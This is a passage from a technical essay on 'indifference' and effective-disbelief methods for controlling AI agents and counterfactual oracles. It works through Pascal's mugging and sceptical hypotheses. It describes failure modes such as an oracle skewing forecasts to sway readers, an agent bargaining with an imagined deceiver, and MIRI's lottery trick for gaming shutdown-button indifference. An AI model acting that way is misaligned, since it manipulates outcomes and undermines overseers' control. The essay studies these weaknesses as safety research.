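The reversal seems harmless if the agent acts as if there had been a coincidence in the gas and everything else were normal. But the coincidence is only one possible explanation of why ON arrived, and Armstrong doesn't estimate how probable each explanation is. We can compare them using invented numbers.

Let the probability of a miracle be 10⁻²⁰. The probability that a miracle happens and reproduces ON is then

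10⁻²⁰ × 8 × 10⁻³¹ = 8 × 10⁻⁵¹

Suppose someone monitors the wire beyond the gas and resends the ON signal if the noise destroys it, so that nobody notices the miracle. If there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that such a person exists, the probability of a miracle followed by a restored signal is 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. That is more than ten billion times the probability of the coincidence. By the dominance condition, the agent acts as if somebody had restored the signal, even though it initially considers that person's existence no more likely than the miracle.

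This could change what the agent does, because a person who secretly restores a signal has some purpose, unlike a coincidence. The agent might try to find out who that person is and what else they intend, or look for a way to bargain with them.

The result depends on how the designer defines X. If X is "the noise overwrites the signal inside the gas", the world with the restored signal counts as an X world. If X also requires that nobody interferes with the signal after it leaves the gas, the agent's utility is constant in that world too, so this deceiver no longer affects the agent's choices. The designer would then have to exclude every other kind of interference in the same way.

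A looser definition would change the agent's predictions even before the signal arrives. Suppose X is "the original signal does not get through". Someone could then bring about X without the gas, by cutting the wire and sending ON themselves. If that also has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, it accounts for half of the X worlds from the start. The agent would then plan as if the other AI had about a one-half chance of erasing itself, rather than as if it were certain to.

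The agent might also have misread the code. If a fault would make it see ON one time in 10¹² when another code had arrived, the probability of a miracle followed by a misreading is 10⁻³². This is a hundred million times the deceiver's probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. The agent would then keep its plans and act as if the other AI had erased itself and the agent's own sensor were broken.

### Changing the prior or the utilities

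Under the rule in *Utility vs Probability*, raising the stakes in the X worlds is equivalent to raising the odds of X. But Armstrong has used the example of a coin to argue that changing an agent's utilities differs from changing its prior.

Suppose we want an AI to act as if a fair coin had a 2/3 chance of landing heads. We could give it a prior of 2/3 for heads, but the more it studies the coin and the physics of tossing it, the closer its probability will get to 1/2. If we instead double its rewards in the worlds where the coin lands heads, it will continue to act as if the chance were 2/3, however much data it collects showing that the coin is fair. Its real odds for heads are 1:1, but the doubled rewards make it act on odds of 2:1. It can still learn that the coin is biased. If it found that the coin lands heads only a quarter of the time, its real odds would be 1:3, and it would act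 on odds of 2:3, as if heads had a 40% chance.

In the comments on *Utility vs Probability*, a reader asks Armstrong for any case in which changing utilities and changing probabilities lead to different results, and says that if there isn't one, it is very unlikely that one method is safe and the other dangerous. Armstrong replies that other people's suggestions for giving an AI false beliefs had all seemed to fail, so changing utilities felt safer. He later adds a better reason, which is that anyone who changes one probability also has to adjust all the related ones, whereas a change in utility is automatically consistent. But a standard way to make X more probable is to multiply the probability of every world where X is true by the same factor, and this is consistent too. It has the same effect as observing evidence for X, and the same effect on choices as Armstrong's change of utilities.

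The coin example does not contradict this, because it changes the prior in a different way. An AI that gives heads a 2/3 chance because it thinks the coin is biased will correct itself after enough tosses. If we instead double the probability of every world in which the next toss lands heads, previous tosses can't remove the distortion, and the AI will act as it would if its rewards in those worlds were doubled.

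Even the difference in the coin example disappears when the agent supposes the event. Armstrong says that the two methods coincide if the designer sets the probability or the stakes of one outcome to zero, since evidence can't change a zero prior. Christiano was therefore right that the two kinds of agent make the same choices.

Accurate beliefs still have some advantages for the designer. Anyone who reads out the agent's probabilities can see what it believes happened, and the agent will behave normally again as soon as someone restores its original utilities. An agent with a zero prior has lost the relative probability of X and not-X, so someone would have to supply it again.

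### Effective disbelief

The derivation so far covers a single choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend it to an agent that acts and observes over many steps. They call the aim "effective disbelief", meaning that the agent behaves as if some event Z could never happen. In our terms, Z is the failure of X. If an agent disbelieves in Z, its expected reward is

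V_¬Z(R, π, h_t) = Σ R(h_n) · I_¬Z(h_n) · μ(h_n | h_t, π) / I_¬Z(h_t)

Here h_t is the history of the agent's actions and observations up to time t, and h_n is a complete history. The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The world model μ gives the probability of each complete history, given the history so far and the policy. R(h_n) is the reward for a complete history, and I_¬Z(h_n) is the probability that Z did not happen in it. The sum runs over all complete histories. Dividing by I_¬Z(h_t), the probability that Z does not happen given the history so far, is the rescaling step of conditioning.

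An agent with accurate beliefs, whose reward is fixed at c whenever Z happens, values the same policy at

c · I_Z(h_t) + I_¬Z(h_t) · V_¬Z(R, π, h_t)

The choice of policy affects only the last factor, so whatever is best for the agent that disbelieves in Z is also best for the agent with the fixed reward. This holds only if Z is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call "unriggable", meaning that the agent's policy can never change Z's probability.

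A robot at a concert venue illustrates the method. At the door, the robot decides who gets a wristband saying "18 AND OVER". Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for serving a drink to a visitor with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a visitor without one. Half the visitors are old enough to drink, and judging them by appearance gives the right answer two times out of three. The robot can ask for identification, but it loses 1 each time it does. A human checks 1% of the visitors, corrects any mistake about the wristband, and fines the robot 1 for it. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because it can then sell more drinks. This earns it 0.99 per visitor on average, compared with about 0.50 if it judged visitors by their appearance.

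The designers can fix this by making the robot's reward constant whenever no human checks the visitor. The robot then acts as if a human checked every visitor. If a visitor looks old enough, giving them a wristband has a 2/3 chance of earning 1 from a drink and a 1/3 chance of costing 1 in a fine, so it is worth 1/3. Withholding the wristband is worth 0, because the human would give one to any adult the robot had refused, and the fine would cancel the profit on the drink. If the visitor looks too young, giving them a wristband is worth −1/3. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to visitors it thinks are probably adults.

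The robot's beliefs remain accurate. When a visitor who looks old enough keeps the wristband and no fine arrives, the robot still thinks there is only about a 67% chance that the visitor is an adult. But if a human did check, the lack of a fine means that the visitor is definitely an adult. Because the robot values only that case, it would bet everything on "adult" at any odds.

No sceptical hypothesis appears in this example because human checks are fairly common. The denominator starts at 1% and falls only to about 0.7% for the visitor with the wristband. For the agent at the wire, it starts at 10⁻²⁰. It falls to 10⁻⁴⁰ if we count the deceiver's world and ignore misreadings, or to 8 × 10⁻⁵¹ if only the coincidence is left.

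As the denominator approaches zero, the numerator shrinks with it, so the expected reward remains an ordinary average of rewards, but over fewer and stranger histories. If the denominator reaches zero, the formula becomes 0/0, and we can no longer use it to predict what the disbelieving agent would do. The agent with the fixed reward then values every policy at c and has no reason to prefer one over another. The two agents are therefore equivalent only while X remains possible.

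A real agent could have trouble well before that. Computers usually store a number to about 16 significant digits. If c is 1 and two policies differ in expected reward by 10⁻⁴⁰, the computer will round both expected rewards to 1, and the agent will treat the policies as equally good. So although the value of c makes no difference in theory, a designer would do better to set it to zero or have the agent calculate V_¬Z directly.

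The accuracy of the model matters even more. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true world model μ and uses it. They add that if the agent's model differs from μ, the designer has to apply the method within that model. This keeps the agent's behaviour equivalent to disbelief, but it doesn't make the model right about extremely improbable histories. Suppose the true probability of a miracle followed by a restored signal is 10⁻⁶⁰, which makes the coincidence billions of times more probable. If the agent's model puts it at 10⁻⁴⁰, the agent will act as if there were a deceiver. An error of this size has no noticeable effect on ordinary predictions, so no realistic amount of testing would reveal it.

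### The hidden channel

Readers of Armstrong's proposals soon raised the problem of strange explanations. In the case they discussed, X is a burst of random noise that corrupts an oracle's message before anyone can read it. One reader asked what would happen if believing X led the oracle to infer Y, that some mysterious process lets people recover the message anyway. The oracle might then change its message to influence them. The reader argued that if Armstrong's method makes the oracle act exactly as if it believed X, the method must also make it act as if it had inferred Y.

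Armstrong accepted this, but said it happens only after the oracle sees evidence that people have read the message. Before that, Y is very improbable even if X happens, so the oracle has almost nothing to gain by planning for it. Afterwards, Y has happened in nearly all the remaining worlds where X happened. The oracle then acts on Y, although it knows that neither X nor Y is likely to have happened. Armstrong did not think this was a serious problem for an oracle, since the operators can switch it off first. In his post on the Kennedy agent, he says they can reset it. By the end of the exchange, he and the reader no longer disagreed.

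We can test his reply in the toy market, where a company that would have earned 6 earns 4.2 plus 60% of any forecast that investors read. Suppose that the oracle loses reward in proportion to the square of its error. Let y be the probability, within the X worlds, that investors will read its next forecast. The best forecast is then

6 + 0.72y / (1 − 0.84y)

For the thank-you note and the afternoon of messages, we can use the shares within X from the earlier examples, and assume that investors will read the next forecast only if there has been a leak.

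| Evidence so far | Most probable explanation within X | y | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody will read the forecast | one in a million | 6.0000007 |
| A thank-you note | A copy leaked | 10/11 | 8.77 |
| An afternoon of detailed messages | Somebody forged them | 0.01% | 6.00007 |

Armstrong's reply holds for the original forecast, where the possibility of a leak changes the number by less than a millionth. After the thank-you note, the oracle's forecast is far too high for its designers' purposes. After the afternoon of messages, the oracle acts as if it were the victim of an elaborate forgery. Even so, its forecast is almost normal, because a forger who keeps the answer private doesn't affect the company's profits. To predict an agent's choice, we therefore have to work out what each action would lead to if the most probable explanation were true. A more capable oracle with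 other ways to earn reward might still try to influence the forger.

The reply also depends on how much the oracle could gain if Y were true. If changing the message reduces its reward by 1 but would increase it by ten million in the worlds where Y happens, a one in a million chance of Y is enough to make the change worthwhile before any evidence arrives. The toy oracle has no such opportunity, because it can gain at most the reward for a perfect forecast.

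Another reader thought the design could not be fixed. He argued that an oracle confined to the X worlds would think it likely that people had some other way to see its message before it entered the noisy channel, or that they were really questioning an identical copy of it. The oracle would then in effect be choosing the copy's answer along with its own. Without evidence to the contrary, most such possibilities are no more likely given X than they were before. But some may not be improbable to begin with. If operators often run several copies of an oracle and publish one copy's answer, Y could have a probability of one in ten before the oracle has seen anything, and its best first forecast would be about 6.08. Armstrong's reply applies only if the operators avoid practices like this.

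### An agent that tries to make X true

The derivation assumed that the agent has no influence over X. Without that assumption, the expected utility of an action is

EU(α) = c + P(X if α) · [u(α if X) − c]

The probability of X now depends on the action, so it no longer cancels out when the agent compares actions. The agent has a reason to make X more probable if it expects to do better than c in the X worlds, and to prevent X if it expects to do worse.

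*Utility vs Probability* suggests choosing the constant so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not X happens. The designer can do this only by using the agent's own probability estimates. Even then, an event that occurs before X can make the two expected utilities unequal. If X is the result of a coin toss and someone the agent dislikes has bet on it, the agent will prefer the result that makes that person lose.

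Researchers at MIRI found another problem with compensating the agent in this way. In the version they studied, X is that the agent's shutdown button stays unpressed, and the compensation makes the agent's expected utility equal to its expected utility given X. The agent could therefore buy a lottery ticket and build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. It would then have won the lottery in every world where X holds, so it rates this plan very highly. The researchers call this an infinite improbability drive. Armstrong's original method uses a random event that the agent can't influence, which seems to prevent the trick, although the critic who described the businessperson's bet was not sure that anyone could prove it.

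More surprisingly, the agent might try to change the past. One reader considered an agent that values only the worlds where Kennedy was not assassinated. For the agent to be in such a world, either an extraordinarily effective conspiracy faked the assassination, or the assassination happened but the agent can somehow undo it. Undoing it would require very strange physics, but after enough investigation the conspiracy is also extremely improbable.

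Suppose the worlds where Kennedy survived now have a combined probability of 10⁻²⁰ and are each worth up to 10 more than the constant. Acting on the assumption that he survived is then worth at most 10⁻¹⁹. If research into changing the past has even a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success, it is worth 10⁻¹⁷, a hundred times as much. The agent would give up everything else to do this research, whereas an ordinary agent would ignore both possibilities.

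An agent doesn't always need contrary evidence to reach this point. An oracle whose answer has a one in a million chance of erasure would ignore a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of changing the outcome. But at the wire, the probability of a miracle is only 10⁻²⁰ from the start. If the agent estimates that it has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of finding a way to cause one, and it expects to do better than c in the X worlds, it will begin trying before the designers send the signal.

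## Predicting the choices of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser

After an afternoon of messages from the oracle, an ordinary agent, which cares about every world and excludes no explanation, still put the probability of a deceiver at only about one in a trillion. An explanation that improbable normally has no effect on what the agent does, but it can determine the choice if enormous stakes depend on it or if the agent has no other reason to prefer one option.

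Let p be the agent's posterior for a demon. Suppose that action α is better than action ω by an amount g in the ordinary worlds, and worse by an amount s in the demon worlds. Then

EU(α) − EU(ω) = (1 − p) · g − p · s

The agent chooses ω if s exceeds g(1 − p)/p, which is nearly g/p when p is small. With a posterior of 10⁻¹² and a sure gain of 1, the agent chooses ω only if more than about 10¹² is at stake in the demon worlds.

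An agent manages a hospital's deliveries and values each life saved at 1. If it sends a van today, it will save one patient. It also assigns a probability of 10⁻¹² to the hypothesis that a demon runs the world as a simulation and will kill a large number of simulated people elsewhere if the van leaves. If that number is a billion, the expected loss is a thousandth of a life, and the agent sends the van. If the number is 10¹⁵, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, and the agent doesn't send the van, even though it is almost certain that the patient will die without anyone else being saved.

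Most demons fail this test, because s measures only the difference that the agent's own choice makes. Descartes's demon only deceives the agent, and if the hospital is an illusion, neither sending the van nor keeping it achieves anything, so s is zero. It is also zero for a demon that will destroy everything whatever the agent does with the van. To change the decision, a demon has to react to what the agent does and control a great deal, since a trillion lives is roughly ten times the number of people who have ever lived.

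The agent can't investigate its way out of this, since no observation counts against a perfect demon.

### When the ordinary outcomes are equal

Now suppose the garage holds two identical vans, either of which would save the patient. The agent has no reason to prefer one in the ordinary worlds, so g is zero and the formula reduces to −p · s. Any imbalance among the demon worlds then determines the choice, however small p is. The table uses a posterior of 10⁻¹² throughout.

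| Advantage of α in ordinary worlds (g) | Advantage of ω in demon worlds (s) | p · s | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁹ | 0.001 | α |
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | ω |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | α |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | ω |
| 0 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ | ω |

The middle rows show a near tie, such as one van having a one in a billion lower chance of breaking down than another. A difference that small is usually enough to stop demons from affecting the decision, and options in the physical world nearly always have some such difference.

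Exact ties are more likely if the designer's utility function counts only a few things. An agent that gets 1 unit of utility for a delivery before noon may be indifferent between parking the van in its bay and leaving it across the fire exit. The agent loses no utility if considering demon worlds breaks the tie, but a blocked exit could harm people in the building. The designer can easily prevent this by adding a preference for the bay worth, say, a millionth of a unit, which would outweigh demon stakes of up to a million units.

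An agent that values only the worlds where X happens faces a tie of this kind in every choice, because its utility is constant in all other worlds.

### Pascal's mugging

A demon with strange demands is easier to take seriously if somebody claims to have its powers. Yudkowsky invented such a case in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more than it contains. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger claims to have magical powers and raises the offer.

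Russell (2022) works through the calculation in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to the dialogue. Pascal thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger is honest. The mugger offers him 10¹⁸ days of happy life, so the offer is worth 100 days to him on average. Because the wallet is worth only one day, he hands it over.

The natural objection is that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promises grow. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way about money, and that the mugger doesn't object. In Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), Pascal uses a formula that gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss. Whenever he would promise x days, she will have 2ˣ colleagues silently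 promise the same. These extra promises are enough to offset the falling probability, so Pascal's expected gain becomes infinite. He could choose a steeper formula, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

The problem arises even without a mugger. An agent with a simplicity prior already considers the demon that will kill 10¹⁵ people, and the demon that will kill 10³⁰ people takes hardly any longer to describe. If the larger number takes ten extra bits, the second demon is about a thousand times less probable, but its stakes are 10¹⁵ times higher. Peter de Blanc proved a general result of this kind in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He constructs a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than any computable function, and therefore faster than their probabilities shrink. With a prior of this type, a computable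 utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded, meaning that there is a fixed limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. For an agent with unbounded utility, it is then undefined which action has the highest expected utility.

### Whether opposite demons cancel

Many people reply that there are as many demons on one side as on the other. For the demon that will kill people if the van leaves, there is another that will kill people if it stays. The reply works if

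p₁ · s₁ = p₂ · s₂

Suppose both demons have a probability of 10⁻¹² and both threaten 10¹⁵ people. Each side then contributes 1,000 expected lives, so they cancel and the agent sends the van to save its one patient. But if the first demon is 1% more probable than the second, the difference is ten expected lives and the agent keeps the van. The patient determines the choice only if the two sides match to within one part in a thousand, or one part in 10¹⁸ if the demons threaten 10³⁰ people. When the ordinary outcomes are tied, any difference between the two sides determines the choice.

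A simplicity prior doesn't guarantee any of this. If "kill them if the van leaves" takes one bit fewer to describe than "kill them if the van stays", the first demon is twice as probable. Yudkowsky adds that even perfectly balanced priors would not stay balanced. A mugger who says he will save people is at least slightly more likely to save them than to kill them, and with enough lives at stake, that slight difference is enough to determine the agent's choice.

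Hiller and Hasan defend cancelling by arguing that the mugger's trick is to draw attention to a remote possibility on one side but not to its counterparts on the other.

Pascal might just as easily get his days of bliss from a stranger who rewards him for refusing. On this argument, every unlikely outcome of handing over the wallet is matched by an outcome of keeping it that has the same probability and reward, as far as Pascal can tell. He can therefore ignore both sets of outcomes. The argument doesn't extend to every small probability. Moving away from a mugger who might knock you out lowers that risk without creating a matching one.

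This is convincing if Pascal's evidence supports both sides equally. But Pascal could be unable to say which total is larger without having grounds to think them equal, and an agent with a definite prior has two definite totals. Hiller and Hasan accept that if the totals were unequal, Pascal should perhaps take the offer.

They also suggest that the mugger's request is evidence against his claim, since a being with such powers would hardly bother with a wallet. That may well be right, but if the request makes generous muggers less probable than strangers who reward refusal, Pascal keeps his wallet because of those strangers, and his decision still depends on the demon worlds.

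Deceivers with a recognisable motive are even less likely to cancel out. For example, the forger is more likely to reward the oracle for acting on his messages than for ignoring them.

### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Pascal's Muggle* examines a different way to stop the mugger, a "leverage penalty" that reduces a claim's prior in proportion to its stakes. If the mugger says that five dollars will save N lives, the agent gives this a prior of at most 1/N, so the expected benefit is at most one life, however large N is. Yudkowsky takes the justification from Robin Hanson. In a world with N people, only a handful can be able to decide the fate of all the others, so a person picked at random has roughly a 1/N chance of being one of them.

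In his story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. The agent refuses, even after the mugger tears open the sky and a giant image of him appears there while people in the next street scream. The agent would need around 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, and nobody can take in that much. The chance that all its neurons rearranged themselves by accident and produced the experience is tiny, but far greater than one in a googolplex. The agent can accept that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but it has to conclude that he is lying about the lives.

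The penalty has in effect ruled out the honest explanation before any evidence arrives, much as a zero prior did for the agent that denied Kennedy's assassination. The remaining probability goes to hallucination and deceit. The same thing can happen without a mugger, such as when a colleague shows the agent some simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would give people alive today influence over all of them. The agent therefore has to reject the equations, however well they fit.

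Smaller stakes don't cause this trouble. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the hundred billion humans who have lived so far determine whether it does. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. But an agent can become a Muggle even with a prior of one in a million if it accepts that number without question and dismisses all contrary evidence as probable self-delusion.

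Yudkowsky considers two ways out. One is to keep the penalty and follow the arithmetic. If the torn sky is L times more probable if the mugger is honest than if he isn't, the expected benefit becomes

L · (1/N) · N = L

When L is a billion, the agent pays the five dollars because it expects to save a billion lives on average, even though it is almost certain that it will save nobody. Its decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number of lives promised. Yudkowsky finds this behaviour sensible but is suspicious of the agent's state of mind.

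He also wants to combine the leverage penalty with a simplicity penalty, so that the total over all hypotheses converges. A demon hypothesis with k extra bits of complexity and stakes of N contributes about 2⁻ᵏ · (1/N) · N, or 2⁻ᵏ. For 40 bits that is about 10⁻¹² of a life whatever the demon threatens, so the hospital agent sends its van. The demon hypothesis can still break an exact tie between options, because 10⁻¹² is more than zero.

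He would rather the agent reconsider its prior. He imagines himself staring at the torn sky and saying, "You turned into a cat", meaning that he has seen something he thought could not happen. An agent with good priors should almost never meet strong evidence for a hypothesis to which it gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If it does, it has probably misjudged the prior or the strength of the evidence, and should work out which.

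The mugger reasonably objects that if a torn sky would persuade Yudkowsky, then by the rules of conditioning his present probability can't be anywhere near as low as he claims, and he should pay now. Yudkowsky admits that he is being incoherent, but says that a reasoner with limited computing power can't avoid it. For example, someone may give a theorem a 50% chance until he learns from a lemma that it follows from axioms he already accepted. Seeing real evidence can reveal this sort of mistake in a prior in a way that merely imagining the evidence can't.

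This seems right for people, but it is less useful for predicting an idealised agent, which has no errors of calculation to discover. Yudkowsky concedes that the rule doesn't specify when the agent should reconsider or what its new prior should be. A deceiver can also exploit the rule by staging a spectacle impressive enough to make the agent abandon the prior that protected it. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post that defends priors penalising large stakes, also grants that an agent with such a prior might still take some long-shot gambles.

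### Limiting utility

A designer can instead limit how good or bad any outcome can be. If the hospital agent's utility always lies between minus a million and plus a million, no demon can threaten a difference of more than two million. At a posterior of 10⁻¹², that difference changes expected utility by at most two millionths of a unit, so a sure gain of 1 outweighs it. If the limit were above about 5 × 10¹¹, a demon's threat could again outweigh the sure gain. A limit on utility doesn't help with exact ties either.

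Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate a drawback of this. You have one more year to live, and the devil offers you ten years with a probability of 0.999 instead. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers their probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living at all. To avoid this outcome, you must either refuse some trade, however many years it offers, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. An agent with bounded utility refuses a trade. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to accept for suffering, because further years of misery do not seem to become less bad.

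If an agent values only the X worlds, a limit would protect it only from demons that are very improbable even within X. A deceiver can be probable within X, and such a deceiver can influence the agent without unusual stakes. The toy oracle's reward was limited, but the thank-you note still distorted its forecast.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Petra Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a rule under which the agent treats very improbable outcomes as impossible, then maximises expected utility as usual. With a threshold of one in a billion, the hospital agent ignores the 10⁻¹² demon whatever it threatens. The rule also deals with ties, since the agent is indifferent between the vans once it ignores the demon worlds.

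Any event can be divided into improbable parts. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he is very unlikely to knock Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second, but Pascal would be foolish to ignore the risk in all of them. The designer therefore has to decide how finely to divide the possibilities before applying the threshold, and different divisions can lead to different choices.

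The rule also dismisses long shots that most people would take. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek imagines a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if you give her your pocket change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. He would pay her, but he would not pay a man who offers to save a quadrillion people by magic, even if the expected values were the same. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits our picture of the world, whereas the magic would force us to discard that picture. He proposes that an agent may ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that occur only on theories of the world that the agent has very little confidence in.

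Kaczmarek's principle suits Cartesian demons better than a numerical threshold does. It gives less protection against human deceivers, because a forger fits the ordinary picture of the world. The principle also permits agents to ignore outlandish possibilities without requiring them to, so an observer who knows that an agent follows it still can't tell whether the agent will pay the magician.

For an agent that values only X, the threshold can make things worse. If the agent applies it to overall probabilities, it may ignore X itself. With a threshold of one in a billion, the agent at the wire would consider only worlds where its utility is constant, so it would have no reason to do anything. If the agent instead applies the threshold to probabilities conditional on X, it may ignore the innocent leaks. After the afternoon of messages, forgery has a probability of 99.99% and innocent leaks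 have 0.01%, so a threshold of one in a thousand would make the agent act as if forgery were certain. Kaczmarek's version would at least rule out the demons conditional on X while keeping both leaks and forgery as possible explanations.

### Accepting the result

The remaining option is to let the agent always follow its expected utilities, which philosophers call fanaticism, or recklessness. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that the alternatives are worse. An agent that avoids fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs like the devil's early offers, and its choices can depend on remote events that it cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

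But accepting fanaticism also causes problems, as Kosonen shows with the St Petersburg game. You toss a coin until it lands heads and win 2ⁿ happy lives, where n is the number of tosses. The expected prize is infinite, so a fanatic prefers an unplayed game to any finite prize. Suppose she holds a ticket for a slightly better game, which gives one extra life. Whatever she wins will be finite, so she would then pay $100 to exchange it for a new ticket to the ordinary game. She can foresee this, so she will pay $50 now to prevent herself from trading, although she could avoid the trade for free by declining every offer. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) removes a related oddity by assigning such games infinite values of different sizes, so that a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain. This requires abandoning or reformulating one of the standard axioms of expected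 utility.

Russell asks whether Pascal could accept the theory and still keep his wallet by allowing for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. The average chance is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If a mugger seems to be the more honest kind and offers what looks like 1.5 times the wallet's value, the offer is worth only 0.75 wallets, and Pascal should plan to refuse. But a mugger who seems to be the less honest kind has to promise 10,000 times as much for his offer to look equally good, and by Pascal's present estimate that offer is worth about 7,500 wallets. So Pascal plans to trust the muggers who look less honest. Russell finds that allowing for error reduces the value of some offers by a finite factor, so a large enough promise still succeeds.

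To predict a fanatical agent, an observer has to know the probabilities it assigns to the least likely hypotheses it can represent, since a tiny error in any of them could reverse the predicted choice.

Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism does not apply to the agent that values only X. A fanatic pursues a one in a trillion chance only if success would be worth more than a trillion times what she gives up, whereas an agent that values only X will act on the same chance for a single unit of utility.

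## Choosing the supposed event, its probability and a stopping point

The designer of an agent that values only the X worlds has to keep strange explanations improbable within those worlds. The designer can do much of this before the agent starts running, by choosing a suitable event and probability. After that, the main precaution is to switch the agent off before it sees much evidence against X.

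### An event the agent can neither influence nor foresee

If the agent can affect X, it may put all its effort into causing or preventing it. Besides chaotic processes and unrevealed past results, Armstrong suggests using something that depends on the AI's own decisions in a way it can't work out. He also has a test for whether an agent can suppose the event without reaching odd conclusions. Let B be anything that happens before X, and A something after it that X ought to affect. The designer wants

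P(B | X) ≈ P(B), but P(A | X) ≠ P(A)

An oracle that supposes the erasure of its answer should expect a different future, since investors can't react to a forecast they never see. But it shouldn't change its mind about last week. Bayes's theorem shows when this condition holds:

P(B | X) = P(B) · P(X | B) / P(X)

Supposing X leaves the probability of B unchanged only if X is equally likely with and without B.

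Suppose the operators ignore this and erase the answer whenever the power fails within an hour. There is a storm 1% of the time, and the power fails in one in 100 stormy hours but only one in 100,000 calm hours. Given a power failure, the chance of a storm is then 91%. If the operators ask for the day's umbrella sales, the oracle will predict high sales, and they will read its prediction in fine weather. A random number generator avoids this because its output doesn't depend on the weather.

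A scrambling point can serve the same purpose. In the Kennedy case, the miracle connects a past without an assassination to the future that everyone else expects. The oracle needs the reverse, one past that can lead to two different futures. Its designer can arrange this by sending the answer down a noisy wire.

Armstrong points out that the oracle's case is harder. The Kennedy agent needs only one route from its imagined past to what it now sees, and a complicated world with enough chance events will probably contain one. For the oracle, the designer's noise has to be independent of every realistic past. If the oracle is clever enough to find a pattern in the noise, an erasure gives it information about the past, and the design fails the test.

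The timing of the event also matters. Christiano described a similar way of supervising AI systems, in which a person checks a random sample of the system's decisions. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends drawing the sample only after the system has made its decisions. If the system can't predict the draw, the cases people check can't differ noticeably from the cases they don't. A sealed record of a past event is riskier, because the result already exists and a capable agent might find traces of it. The article suggests that researchers would probably never need a cryptographically secure random number generator, but one takes little effort to use and seems a sensible precaution for an agent much better at finding patterns than its designers.

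Armstrong has also described an event that depends on the AI's own probability estimates. A program runs the AI's probability algorithm on each digit from 0 to 9 and outputs the digit with the lowest estimated probability, choosing the highest digit if there is a tie. If the algorithm gave any digit a lower probability than the rest, that digit would come up, so the only stable estimate is 10% for each. The designers know that the output will then always be 9.

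With this method, the designers could make "the digit is 0" the supposed event. The agent would consider it fairly likely, yet the designers would never lose an answer because of it. Armstrong acknowledges that the trick may not last, because the AI might upgrade to an algorithm that can predict its old one, and would then know that the digit is 9. If it valued only the worlds where the digit is 0, it could act only on hypotheses in which someone had tampered with the program or it had misunderstood how the program works.

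Some oracles need a reader because their designers define accuracy by how the reader reacts. For these, Armstrong suggests isolating the first reader and having the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb will go off before that person can talk to anyone else. By his test, the designer should choose the imagined bomb's trigger carefully, because an oracle that supposes an ordinary nuclear attack will infer that a war has been brewing, and its answers will reflect that. An explosion triggered by random noise doesn't have this problem.

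### How improbable the event can be

Designers have an obvious reason to make X rare, which is that they can't use the oracle's answer when X happens. But the sceptical hypotheses that Christiano raised under Armstrong's post set a lower bound, which is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that X happens in the ordinary way, and s the probability that X happens and some sceptical hypothesis is true. The share of the sceptical hypotheses within X is then

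s / (s + p)

If s is 10⁻⁹, this share is 0.1% when p is 10⁻⁶, 50% when p is 10⁻⁹, and 99.9% when p is 10⁻¹². To keep it below 1%, p has to be at least 99 times s, or about one in ten million.

Here s is much smaller than the total probability of all sceptical hypotheses. Suppose a demon has a probability of one in a thousand but does not affect the random number generator. Erasure is then as rare in the demon's world as in the ordinary one, so the demon's probability given X is still one in a thousand, whatever p is. The lower bound comes from hypotheses that make X much more likely than p, for example that somebody has rigged the generator, or that the agent is in a simulation whose operators study erasures. If we accept Schwitzgebel's 1% for radical scepticism and suppose that one ten-millionth of it involves such an erasure, s is 10⁻⁹.

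Raising p therefore doesn't help against every deceiver. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, lists several problems that the oracle design leaves unsolved. One is that the oracle may come to believe it is in a simulation whose operators will eventually change the values it has to predict. The operators could do this without making erasures more common, so the operators' share within X would be the same at any p.

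Contrary evidence raises the lower bound. If the evidence is L times more probable under the sceptical hypotheses than in the ordinary X-world, their share becomes

L · s / (L · s + p)

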